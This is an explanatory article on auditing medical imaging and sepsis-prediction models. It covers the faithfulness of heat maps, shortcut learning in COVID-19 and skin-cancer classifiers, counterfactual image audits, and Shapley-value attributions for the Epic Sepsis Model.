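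| Bright elsewhere | The auditor has a lead on a shortcut | The auditor may pursue a fault that does not exist |

Comparing a heat map with a radiologist's outline measures how much they overlap, but not whether the map faithfully shows what the classifier used. A faithful map may score low if the classifier was using a printed mark on the image and the map highlights it. An unfaithful map is no use to an auditor, however closely it follows the outline.

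A map that passes the scrambling test may still be unfaithful, because it can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong thing. Occlusion tests faithfulness more directly. The researcher covers one small square of the image, records how much the score changes, and repeats this for every part of the image. This produces a second map, which is slow to compute, showing how much the score changes when each region is covered.

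*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compared heat maps with occlusion results for 984 boxes radiologists had drawn around findings. On all three networks tested, one type of map overlapped more with the boxes under a lenient standard but agreed less with the occlusion results, so a developer who chose a map by its overlap would have picked the less faithful one.

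The same danger arises when developers train a classifier to keep its heat maps inside the lesion. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a collection of brain scans in which tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. A classifier trained on these scans could keep using those parts even as its heat maps became more confined to the tumour.

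With occlusion, the score may change because of the grey square itself rather than what it covers, since classifiers are rarely trained on X-rays with grey squares on them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, found that the ranking of heat-map methods changed substantially depending on how the researchers filled the removed regions. Realistic counterfactual images are one way to reduce this problem.

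### Newer models and methods

Most of the early results concern convolutional networks. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use "attention" weights to control how much each patch draws on the others. Researchers can display these weights directly as a heat map.

Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, found that attention maps generally outperformed Grad-CAM but did worse than methods designed for transformers. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) found a different ranking on blood-cell and breast-ultrasound images, where Grad-CAM gave precise maps and a method based on attention and gradients gave more scattered ones. For the transformer that Chapagai and colleagues trained, however, Grad-CAM's hit rate on the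 Stanford findings was only 38.1%. No method has performed best consistently enough for an auditor to adopt it without testing it on the model being audited.

Locating lesions with heat maps is harder still in three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network without knowing which model had produced them. He judged that 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan and that none pointed to the core of the lesion. The paper was promoting a rival model, but bias is unlikely to explain why no map located the core.

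The faithfulness of heat maps is more doubtful for vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested several of these models, including three versions of MedGemma, a medical model. They divided each chest X-ray into 256 patches, hid one patch at a time and measured the effect on the answer. If the attention maps were faithful, the brighter patches would tend to affect the answer most. For MedGemma, a patch's brightness gave almost no indication of its effect, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.17 on one dataset and about 0.06 on a second.

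Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when given only the question's text. Because the image made so little difference to the answer, the model's heat map could hardly show which part of the image produced it.

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that none of the vision-language models' maps is faithful, whereas the Grad-CAM maps of two ordinary X-ray classifiers pass their tests. The contrast is weaker for localisation, where 21.4% of the best MedGemma map's brightness fell inside the radiologists' outlines, compared with 20.9% for one of the classifiers. The occlusion results are stronger evidence against the vision-language models.

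Developers still offer such maps. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports and can produce a separate map for a single word, such as "effusion". The developers caution that the maps show the regions the model attended to and do not outline the disease. Sadanandan and Behzadan did not test this model, but their findings suggest that doctors should not assume the attended regions explain the model's answer.

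### Can a map justify a single decision?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods cannot support decisions about individual patients. A clinician reading a heat map has to guess why the bright area mattered, and she tends to assume the reason is the one she would have used herself. If the map is bright over a hazy patch in the lung, she concludes that the classifier detected pneumonia there, but she has no further evidence to check this.

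Ghassemi and colleagues would rely instead on thorough testing, including on data from other hospitals, and oppose making explanations a condition of clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* similarly warns that, for now, such a requirement would mean attaching after-the-fact explanations to models that nobody can interpret directly.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the objection applies mainly to images. They agree that a doctor who recognises a kidney in the bright area cannot know whether the classifier recognised it too, because a pixel means nothing on its own. An entry in a patient's record does have a meaning, so if an explanation attributes a high risk score to body mass index and glucose, the doctor can consider whether that makes sense. This difference is real, but it helps only if those two entries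 actually produced the score, and Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can misrepresent the model.

They also deny that one must choose between explanations and testing. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation might expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. Once the software is in use, doctors can report strange explanations, and several such reports may reveal a fault that no single case would prove. Both arguments use explanations to raise suspicions for someone else to investigate, rather than to justify a decision about one patient. Ghassemi and colleagues largely accept this use.

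Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps could at least warn of individual errors. They trained two classifiers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and ran them on new images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. The classifiers made the same kind of errors as the hip detector. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at the old threshold, although it still ranked the images well. Across the three sites, 47% to 66% of the findings the classifiers flagged were false positives, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

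For each flag, the team measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest as opposed to the rest of the image. They then calculated the AUC for telling correct flags from wrong ones by this measure. For comparison, they did the same with the classifier's confidence, measured by how far its score lay from the threshold. The results for the convolutional network with Grad-CAM were:

| | Concentration of the map | Confidence |
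|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Adding the maps to an error detector based on confidence never improved it meaningfully, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. The team had fitted the detector on NIH data, where predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi they were less likely to be wrong. These maps had passed the scrambling test. They failed to help partly because, in this type of network, a Grad-CAM map before negative values are removed is just the class score divided among the cells, so it adds no independent evidence about whether the score is right.

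The measure is crude, since it would count a shortcut inside the chest as a good location, and a radiologist looking at a map might notice details that a single number leaves out. Software extracted many of the NIH labels from old reports, so some NIH flags counted as wrong may have been right. Even so, the results support Ghassemi and colleagues on images. They also show limits to what a hospital can learn from many maps together. The convolutional network's maps were less concentrated at Stanford than at the NIH for five of six findings, a change that routine monitoring could detect. The transformer's maps became more concentrated overall. The direction of the change did not indicate whether the classifier had become less reliable in either case.

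## Chest X-ray and skin-lesion classifiers audited with altered images

Auditors can learn more than a heat map shows by changing an image and checking how the classifier's output changes. They can move a printed marker from one X-ray to another by hand, or train a second model to make changes that reverse the diagnosis. A group at the University of Washington used both methods on COVID-19 classifiers, then used generated images to audit five skin-cancer classifiers.

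### COVID-19 classifiers that learned to recognise the source

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so developers took positive images from one source and negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained classifiers the same way to find out what the models learned.

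Their first collection followed common practice. The positive images came from a repository of 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones came from 112,120 X-rays taken at the NIH's hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the images, then predicts the diagnosis perfectly, which the team calls worst-case confounding. In an article from the university's Allen School (2021), Janizek explains that this allows an AI system "to just learn to recognize datasets" without learning anything about the disease.

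The second collection was meant to be fairer, as all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several. But the hospitals took them in different periods and in different ways. The beam passed through the patient from front to back, which is common with sicker patients, in 58.1% of the images in the positive repository and 4.7% of those in the negative one.

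DeGrave and colleagues tested each classifier on new images from the collection it was trained on and then on images from the other collection. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one classifier and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other, so they lost about 47% and 60% of their advantage over random guessing. Unlike the hip detector at Stanford, they were much worse at ranking the images from the other collection, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

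DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations. Simpler networks did no better on outside images, nor did networks trained to predict only COVID-19. X-rays chosen for publication might also show more obvious disease than X-rays of people who merely tested positive. The team therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

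### Markers, borders and shoulders

The heat maps were sometimes bright over the lungs, but they were often also bright over the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, over arrows and other annotations, and along the edges of the image. For one positive X-ray, the heat map was bright only over the diaphragm. Radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places outside the lungs.

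The team then trained a generative network, a CycleGAN, to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and the reverse. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, consistent with real differences in disease, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The CycleGAN learned only from the two sets of images, without any classifier's output, so its alterations show which shortcuts were available but not which ones a classifier used. The classifiers reliably changed their predictions on the altered images, so they relied on at least some of the altered features.

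To test individual features, the team edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image up into the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. The outputs are log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), with the corresponding probabilities in brackets.

| Edit | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
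| Negative image given the positive image's marker | −13.86 (one in a million) | −0.01 (50%) |
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 10.00 (99.995%) | 4.37 (98.8%) |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative image | −11.24 (0.001%) | −4.77 (0.8%) |

As a control, the team repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that at most four of these patches had a larger effect than the marker or the shoulders, so the classifier clearly responded to both features. But only the first edit brought an image close to a different answer. A few edited images are also not enough to establish how often a marker determines the diagnosis.

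Other shortcuts are properties of the whole image, so a heat map cannot locate them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) identifies the overall contrast and sharpness of X-rays as shortcuts in COVID-19 data. Even for local features, what a heat map shows depends on the method used to make it. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps of images from Leeds often highlighted the lower lungs, while a more detailed method also highlighted tubes, monitor wires and annotations.

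DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because a test at an outside hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. They trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, which the networks did on both collections with AUCs of at least 0.949. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a classifier could exploit that and still pass the outside test. The argument is sound, but in this audit the outside test revealed the problem, and the explanations then helped identify its causes.

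The classifiers probably did little harm. In Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts*, DeGrave says it is safe to assume that their clinical use is "rare or nonexistent", since doctors diagnose COVID-19 mainly with laboratory tests. But at least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though perhaps only for research.

### How to make a counterfactual image

To learn what a particular classifier uses, the auditor needs images altered in response to its output. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, trained a separate network, the generator, to make such images for each classifier they audited. During training, the generator adjusts its weights to reduce the sum of three penalties:

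total = realism penalty + output penalty + 3 × reconstruction penalty

The team divided the classifier's 0-to-1 scale into ten bands. If the generator receives a photograph and a request for the 0.1-to-0.2 band, the penalty grows as the classifier's score for the new image moves away from 0.15.

The generator must also turn its altered image back into something close to the original. This reconstruction requirement makes the generator less likely to replace the patient's lesion with a different one.

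**Realism.** Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator incurs a penalty when the discriminator succeeds.

The weight on reconstruction controls how much the image may change. Take the imaginary classifier that depends on the mark from a portable X-ray machine, and suppose the auditor requests a low pneumonia score. With invented penalties, three possible results compare as follows:

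| Result | Realism | Output | Reconstruction | Total at weight 3 | Total at weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image unchanged | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mark erased | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10.3 |
| A different, healthy chest | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 90 |

At a weight of 3, erasing the mark gives the lowest total, so the auditor sees the shortcut. At 100, the weight used in the original version of the method, leaving the image unchanged gives the lowest total, so she learns nothing. DeGrave and colleagues lowered the weight until they could see differences between the images but still recognise the lesion.

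They also changed the discriminator. In the original method, it compared generated images that the classifier scored as malignant with real images that had similar scores. If many of those real images contained a ruler, the generator would learn to add rulers to its malignant images even if they didn't affect the classifier's score. The revised discriminator compares generated images with real images of every kind, so the generator is unlikely to learn to add a ruler unless the ruler changes the score.

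The team first discarded pairs whose benign and malignant versions fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold. Training doesn't guarantee plausible images, so two dermatologists then rejected those with visible flaws, such as blotches resembling water droplets. An image had to pass for all five classifiers, and only 92 of 889 ordinary photographs did. The team added 100 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through an instrument that magnifies the lesion and shows deeper layers of skin. The strict selection makes the comparison between classifiers fair, but the audit could have missed a shortcut found mainly in the rejected images.

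Software can also subtract the counterfactual from the original to map what changed, but someone with medical training still has to name the change. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) describes one such method and tests it on tuberculosis and brain-tumour images.

### Five skin-cancer classifiers

The audit covered five classifiers. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The third, ModelDerm, is an academic system, and a later version of it is approved for use in Europe. The fourth, DeepDerm, reproduces an academic classifier whose developers said it performed at the level of dermatologists. The fifth was a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. Developers of several other systems declined to share their models.

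DeGrave and colleagues tested how well each classifier distinguished melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. None performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, the only test images that could not have been in any classifier's training data. These were probably difficult cases, since doctors had considered each lesion suspicious enough to biopsy.

For every selected image, the generator made a more benign and a more malignant version. Two dermatologists compared these versions with each other, not with the original. If the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both versions are blurred, so the viewer does not mistake the blur for something the classifier uses.

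The dermatologists did not know which version was which or which classifier was involved. For each pair, they said which lesion looked more likely to be a melanoma and what differed between the images. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs. The team grouped these descriptions into a list, and for the remaining pairs the dermatologists could choose from the list and still add new descriptions. Twenty pairs took about half an hour. The 192 images and five classifiers made 960 pairs, or about 24 hours of work for each dermatologist.

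### Medically sound and unsound features

All five classifiers used some of the features that dermatologists use. The dermatologists noted darker lesion pigment in most image pairs, more often than any other difference. The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion and to the image's overall colour.

| Feature | Dermatologists | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Suggests melanoma | Raised the score, except in ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
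| More colours in the lesion | Suggests melanoma | Usually raised the score |
| Irregular pigment network | Suggests melanoma | Affected three classifiers on dermoscopic images |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Not in diagnostic guidelines | Raised or lowered the score, depending on the classifier |
| Hair on surrounding skin | No established use | Usually lowered the score on dermoscopic images |
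| Pinker image | No established use | Raised or lowered the score, depending on the classifier |
| Darker surrounding skin | No established use | Raised the score in ordinary photographs |

It is hard to say whether a classifier should use some of these features. Brown spots can indicate age or years of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma. Hair and skin texture may indicate the lesion's location on the body. A pink tint is more likely to come from the lighting or the camera, and the team thinks a classifier almost certainly shouldn't depend on it. ModelDerm's treatment of dark lesions is plainly wrong, though its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs, not dermoscopic images.

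The effect of darker surrounding skin is the most troubling. It was strongest in the copy of the competition winner, which the team had trained only on images of light skin. The classifiers may give darker-skinned patients higher melanoma scores, or they may be reacting to shadows and exposure. The generator can change skin tone and lighting together, so the altered images don't show which explanation is correct. DeGrave and colleagues worry about both, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

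To check the finding about pink tints without using a generator, the team shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection by a fixed amount and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images got lower scores from DeepDerm and higher scores from Scanoma, as the counterfactual images had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 for DeepDerm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other features could not be tested in a comparable way, because existing tools could not reliably change a feature such as a pigment network without changing the rest of the image.

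The dermatologists' counts do not measure how strongly a feature affects the score. A faint change in texture might change the score a lot and go unnoticed, while a darker lesion is easy to see. The dermatologists could also report only differences they had words for, so the results might omit a pattern that affects a classifier's score but means nothing to a doctor.

A classifier that uses medically sensible features is not necessarily accurate. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked malignant, yet other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. One of its false positives was a reasonable mistake, since the lesion was dark with an irregular pigment network and the dermatologists on the team would also have biopsied it. Another suggests a failure mode, because it resulted partly from the surrounding skin having few visible grooves.

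### Measuring how much a classifier relies on a shortcut

An auditor who suspects a shortcut can add it to many test images and measure how much accuracy falls. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues did this with shortcuts they had planted themselves. They added a black circle, like the view through a microscope, to some of the melanoma images in a training set. In other datasets, they put a timestamp on images of diseased digestive tracts, brightened X-rays of enlarged hearts and added static to heart recordings from patients with a thickened heart muscle.

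The team then measured each classifier's accuracy on clean test images and on images from every class with the planted feature added. A classifier that treats the circle as a sign of melanoma will also flag harmless moles that have the circle added. Before the team corrected them, all the image classifiers were much less accurate on the altered images than on the clean ones.

A shortcut already in the data can be harder to add or remove. Pahde and colleagues discuss plasters, which usually appear next to benign lesions, and pacemakers, which are more common in patients with enlarged hearts. Software can paste a plaster onto a photograph, but to remove a pacemaker from an X-ray it has to generate the tissue behind it, and the generated tissue may affect the classifier's output.

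The auditor can instead leave the images alone and rebalance the test set. Suppose 1,000 X-rays are distributed like this:

| | Printed mark | No mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 90 | 10 |
| No pneumonia | 90 | 810 |

A classifier that only detects the mark has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If the auditor selects images so that half the patients in each row have the mark, both figures fall to 50%, which is no better than guessing. This rebalancing uses only real images, but it depends on the rare combinations, and here only ten patients have pneumonia and no mark. It is impossible if those combinations do not exist, for example, if every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another.

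### Removing a shortcut

Relabelling, reweighting and retraining all try to stop the classifier from benefiting from the shortcut.

Developers can relabel training images so that the disease labels match what the images show. DeGrave and colleagues suggest training on a score for how much evidence of COVID-19 is visible, instead of on test results alone. Developers can also label which images contain the shortcut, for use in later steps. Doing this by hand is slow, and Pahde and colleagues automate part of it.

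Researchers first grouped images by their heat maps to find unusual patterns. This revealed the black circles, which always surround the lesion, but not the rulers, which appear in different places. Grouping images by the importance of the network's internal features revealed the rulers. An expert then has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a shortcut or a rare but valid sign.

Given some images with rulers and some without, the software looks for a direction in the network's internal values that separates them. In a simplified example, an image produces the values (2, 1, 0) and the ruler direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its ruler score is

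0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.2.

The software ranks all the images by this score, and people check those near the top. These included images with rulers or pacemakers that were missing from the existing labels.

**Reweighting** makes some images count more than others during training. In the table of 1,000 X-rays, developers could give a weight of 5 to the ten pneumonia images without a mark and the 90 healthy images with one, and a weight of 5/9 to every other image. Marked images would then carry half the weight in both the pneumonia and healthy groups, so the mark would no longer predict pneumonia. But the ten pneumonia images without a mark would have as much influence as the other 90 combined, and the network might memorise them. Reweighting cannot work with worst-case confounding, because there are no pneumonia images without the mark or healthy images with it.

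Developers can remove or alter the affected images and train the classifier again. Pahde and colleagues point out that this requires the full training set, can take a lot of computation and may discard useful information. They tested methods that need less computation. Some briefly continue training with a penalty for using the shortcut, while others edit the network's internal values each time it makes a prediction, with no further training. In the example, the software would edit the values by subtracting 2.2 times the ruler direction, leaving (0.24, −0.32, 0), which has a ruler score of zero.

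If the second value also helped the network to recognise an irregular border, the edit would damage that ability too. Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage. One of their methods limits it by editing only the images that appear to contain the shortcut. It gave these accuracies:

| Planted shortcut | Clean images | Shortcut added to every class |
|---|---|---|
| Black circle, skin lesions | 87% | 60% |
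| Timestamp, digestive tract | 97% | 92% |
| Brightness, chest X-rays | 81% | 76% |

All the correction methods improved accuracy on the altered images, but the skin classifier still lost 27 percentage points when the circle was present. The circle may cover part of the image that the classifier needs, so some of this loss could come from missing information rather than reliance on the shortcut. Either cause would give a hospital reason to worry. The test was also relatively easy because the team knew which shortcut to remove. An auditor working on a real product may find one shortcut and miss another.

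### One opaque model explaining another

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that a counterfactual image is ambiguous because the generator that makes it is itself a neural network that nobody can inspect easily. If hair disappears from the benign version of a photograph, the classifier may use hair, or the generator may be poor at drawing it.

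Their alternative uses no generator. It starts from images that the classifier calls diseased and covers parts of each one to find a small set of pixels that is enough to produce that answer. The rest of the procedure turns an image classified as healthy into one classified as diseased:

1. The software finds the most similar diseased image and collects the pixel values from its small set.
2. It places a rectangle on the healthy image, either at the matching position or where a clinician chooses.
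3. It shifts the pixels inside the rectangle towards the collected values, one step at a time, and runs the classifier after each step.
4. If the answer does not change before the image has altered too much, it tries a larger rectangle. If the answer does change, it smooths the edges and returns the image.

The same inputs always give the same result, and an auditor can trace every new pixel value to a real image.

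Kelly and colleagues compared this method with two generators, a GAN and a diffusion model, on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that classifiers had labeled negative. An altered image counted as a success only if it changed the classifier's answer and stayed within a set distance of the original. The method's best version succeeded on 85% of the brain scans at a strict limit on visual difference, and on 67% of the skin images at a looser one. The generators did better on skin when the limit was looser still, but they often changed most of the picture. The GAN's images also resembled one another far more than the originals did. This suggests that the GAN had learned one standard alteration that changed the classifier's answer, so an auditor studying its images would learn more about the GAN than about the patients' scans.

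The comparison favours the new method in some respects. The method searches for small changes, and the team judged it by how small its changes were. The generators used default settings and had fairly little training data. Nobody has yet tested whether auditors find more real faults with the new images, which Kelly and colleagues leave for later work.

They also argue that an audit does not need realistic images, because an auditor wants to find small changes unrelated to disease that reverse the diagnosis. This is a reasonable way to test a classifier for weaknesses, but a change that no camera or scanner would produce gives little indication of which patients are at risk. A local rectangle is also poorly suited to finding dependence on lighting or colour balance, which were among the main faults in the skin classifiers. The method also begins by covering parts of images with a blank value,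 so it has the same problem as the grey squares in occlusion tests.

The dermatology audit partly addresses the objection about generators. When DeGrave and colleagues trained new generators from scratch, the same features differed between the benign and malignant images, so the results were not accidents of one training run. A bias common to all such generators could still go undetected, which makes the direct colour test more convincing. The evidence for hair, skin grooves and brown spots still depends on the generators and on what two dermatologists noticed in the generated images.

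## False alarms from a hospital sepsis alert

Cinà and colleagues pointed out that the inputs to a risk model, unlike pixels, have meanings that a doctor can assess. The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful test of how much this helps an auditor, because hundreds of American hospitals have used it and several teams have tested it on their own patients. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It updates a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital chooses its own threshold for alerts.

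### Eight alerts for each case

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the published figures give these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
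| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic's own information sheet promised at least 0.76.

The alert's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12% (843 of 6,971). Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

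Epic disputed the study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

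The threshold was within Epic's recommended range. It missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher one would have missed more. The choice of threshold also does not affect the AUC. A better argument for the alert is that 183 patients with sepsis had an alert but did not get antibiotics promptly, so some might have benefited. But the model produced 38 alerts in total for every such patient, and roughly 680 other patients with sepsis got neither an alert nor prompt antibiotics.

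Epic and the study's researchers also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise. His more serious objection was that, during development, Epic had set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore built the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

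### Why most alerts are false

Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the share of all patients who are correctly flagged, and the bottom line adds the false positives. With the Michigan figures:

(0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 0.12.

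An alert therefore raised the probability of sepsis from about 7% to 12%.

A much better model would still produce many false alarms. The imaginary pneumonia classifier described earlier had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If those two figures stay fixed and only the prevalence changes, the results are:

| Prevalence | Positive predictive value | Flags per true case |
|---|---|---|
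| 50% | 89% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 47% | 2.1 |
| 7% | 38% | 2.7 |
| 3% | 20% | 5.0 |
| 1% | 7% | 13.4 |

When fewer than about 11% of patients have sepsis, most flags are false, so a low positive predictive value is weak evidence that the model is faulty. The Michigan model's low AUC is stronger evidence.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

After counting the false alarms, an auditor still has to find out what set them off. One way is to use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a score among the inputs that produced it.

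Suppose a model uses three inputs: heart rate, whether anyone has ordered antibiotics, and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. A patient with a fast heart rate, an antibiotic order and high lactate scores 60. The auditor runs the model on every combination of these inputs, replacing any left out with ordinary values (normal heart rate, no order, normal lactate).

| Inputs kept | Score |
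|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Lactate | 20 |
| Heart rate | 14 |
| Antibiotic order | 34 |
| Lactate and heart rate | 24 |
| Lactate and antibiotic order | 56 |
| Heart rate and antibiotic order | 38 |
| All three | 60 |

The patient scores 50 points more than someone with ordinary values. Lactate adds 10 of these points if it enters the calculation first, but 22 if the antibiotic order is already included. Lactate's Shapley value is its average contribution over all six possible sequences.

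| Order of entry | Lactate | Heart rate | Antibiotic order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, heart rate, antibiotics | 10 | 4 | 36 |
| Lactate, antibiotics, heart rate | 10 | 4 | 36 |
| Heart rate, lactate, antibiotics | 10 | 4 | 36 |
| Heart rate, antibiotics, lactate | 22 | 4 | 24 |
| Antibiotics, lactate, heart rate | 22 | 4 | 24 |
| Antibiotics, heart rate, lactate | 22 | 4 | 24 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 16 | 4 | 30 |

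The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the score with only those inputs kept. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For lactate, the sum is

(1/3)(20 − 10) + (1/6)(24 − 14) + (1/6)(56 − 34) + (1/3)(60 − 38) = 16.

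The three values always add up to the 50 points. Here, 30 of those points come from the antibiotic order, which records what a doctor did rather than the patient's physical condition.

### Correlated inputs

Software often fills in the missing inputs from other patients' records instead of using fixed ordinary values. The interventional version draws them from all patients, while the conditional version uses only patients who match this one on the inputs kept. The two versions agree when the inputs are unrelated. When the inputs are correlated, as they usually are, the results can differ greatly, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

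Suppose a model uses only the antibiotic order, and scores patients 60 with an order and 20 without. Half the patients have an order, and doctors always order a blood culture at the same time. The average score is 40, so a patient with both orders scores 20 points above average, and the explanation has to divide those 20 points between the two orders.

| | Antibiotic order | Blood culture |
|---|---|---|
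| Interventional | 20 | 0 |
| Conditional | 10 | 10 |

The conditional version gives half the credit to the culture, an input the model never uses, because anyone who knows about the culture can infer the antibiotic order. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a similar case and calls such values misleading. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) also defends the interventional version, arguing that an explanation should show what happens when someone changes the model's inputs.

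The interventional version of Shapley values can combine feature values that never occur together. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the example of a person under 16 with a driver's licence. In a hospital, it might be a high lactate result for a patient whose lactate nobody measured. The model's training data contains no such patient, so its score may mean little. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious flaws.

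The interventional version is probably better for an auditor who wants to know which inputs a model uses. Here it would correctly give the blood culture no credit. But if the developers then removed the antibiotic order and retrained the model, the new model could learn to get the same information from the blood culture.

### A score that follows the doctor

Auditors can use attributions to detect when a score rises because clinicians have already acted. The auditor calculates Shapley values for each alert, adds up the points from orders and drugs, and compares the time of those orders with the time of the alert. In the three-input example, suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. The order raises the score from 24 to 60 and triggers an alert about an infection she already suspected. If she had ordered the antibiotics as a routine precaution before surgery, the same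 increase would have triggered a false alarm.

Lactate is harder to classify. The result describes the patient, but doctors often order the test because they already suspect sepsis. A model that treats an unmeasured lactate as normal may therefore be responding partly to the doctor's decision to test, even though the attribution appears to show a sign of disease.

Epic's 2018 model used antibiotics as a predictor. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much the model depended on clinicians' actions, without using Shapley values. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, each time discarding predictions made after a certain point. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had begun to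 act.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before they acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance, and the probability of sepsis after an alert was about the same as the overall rate of 4.9%.

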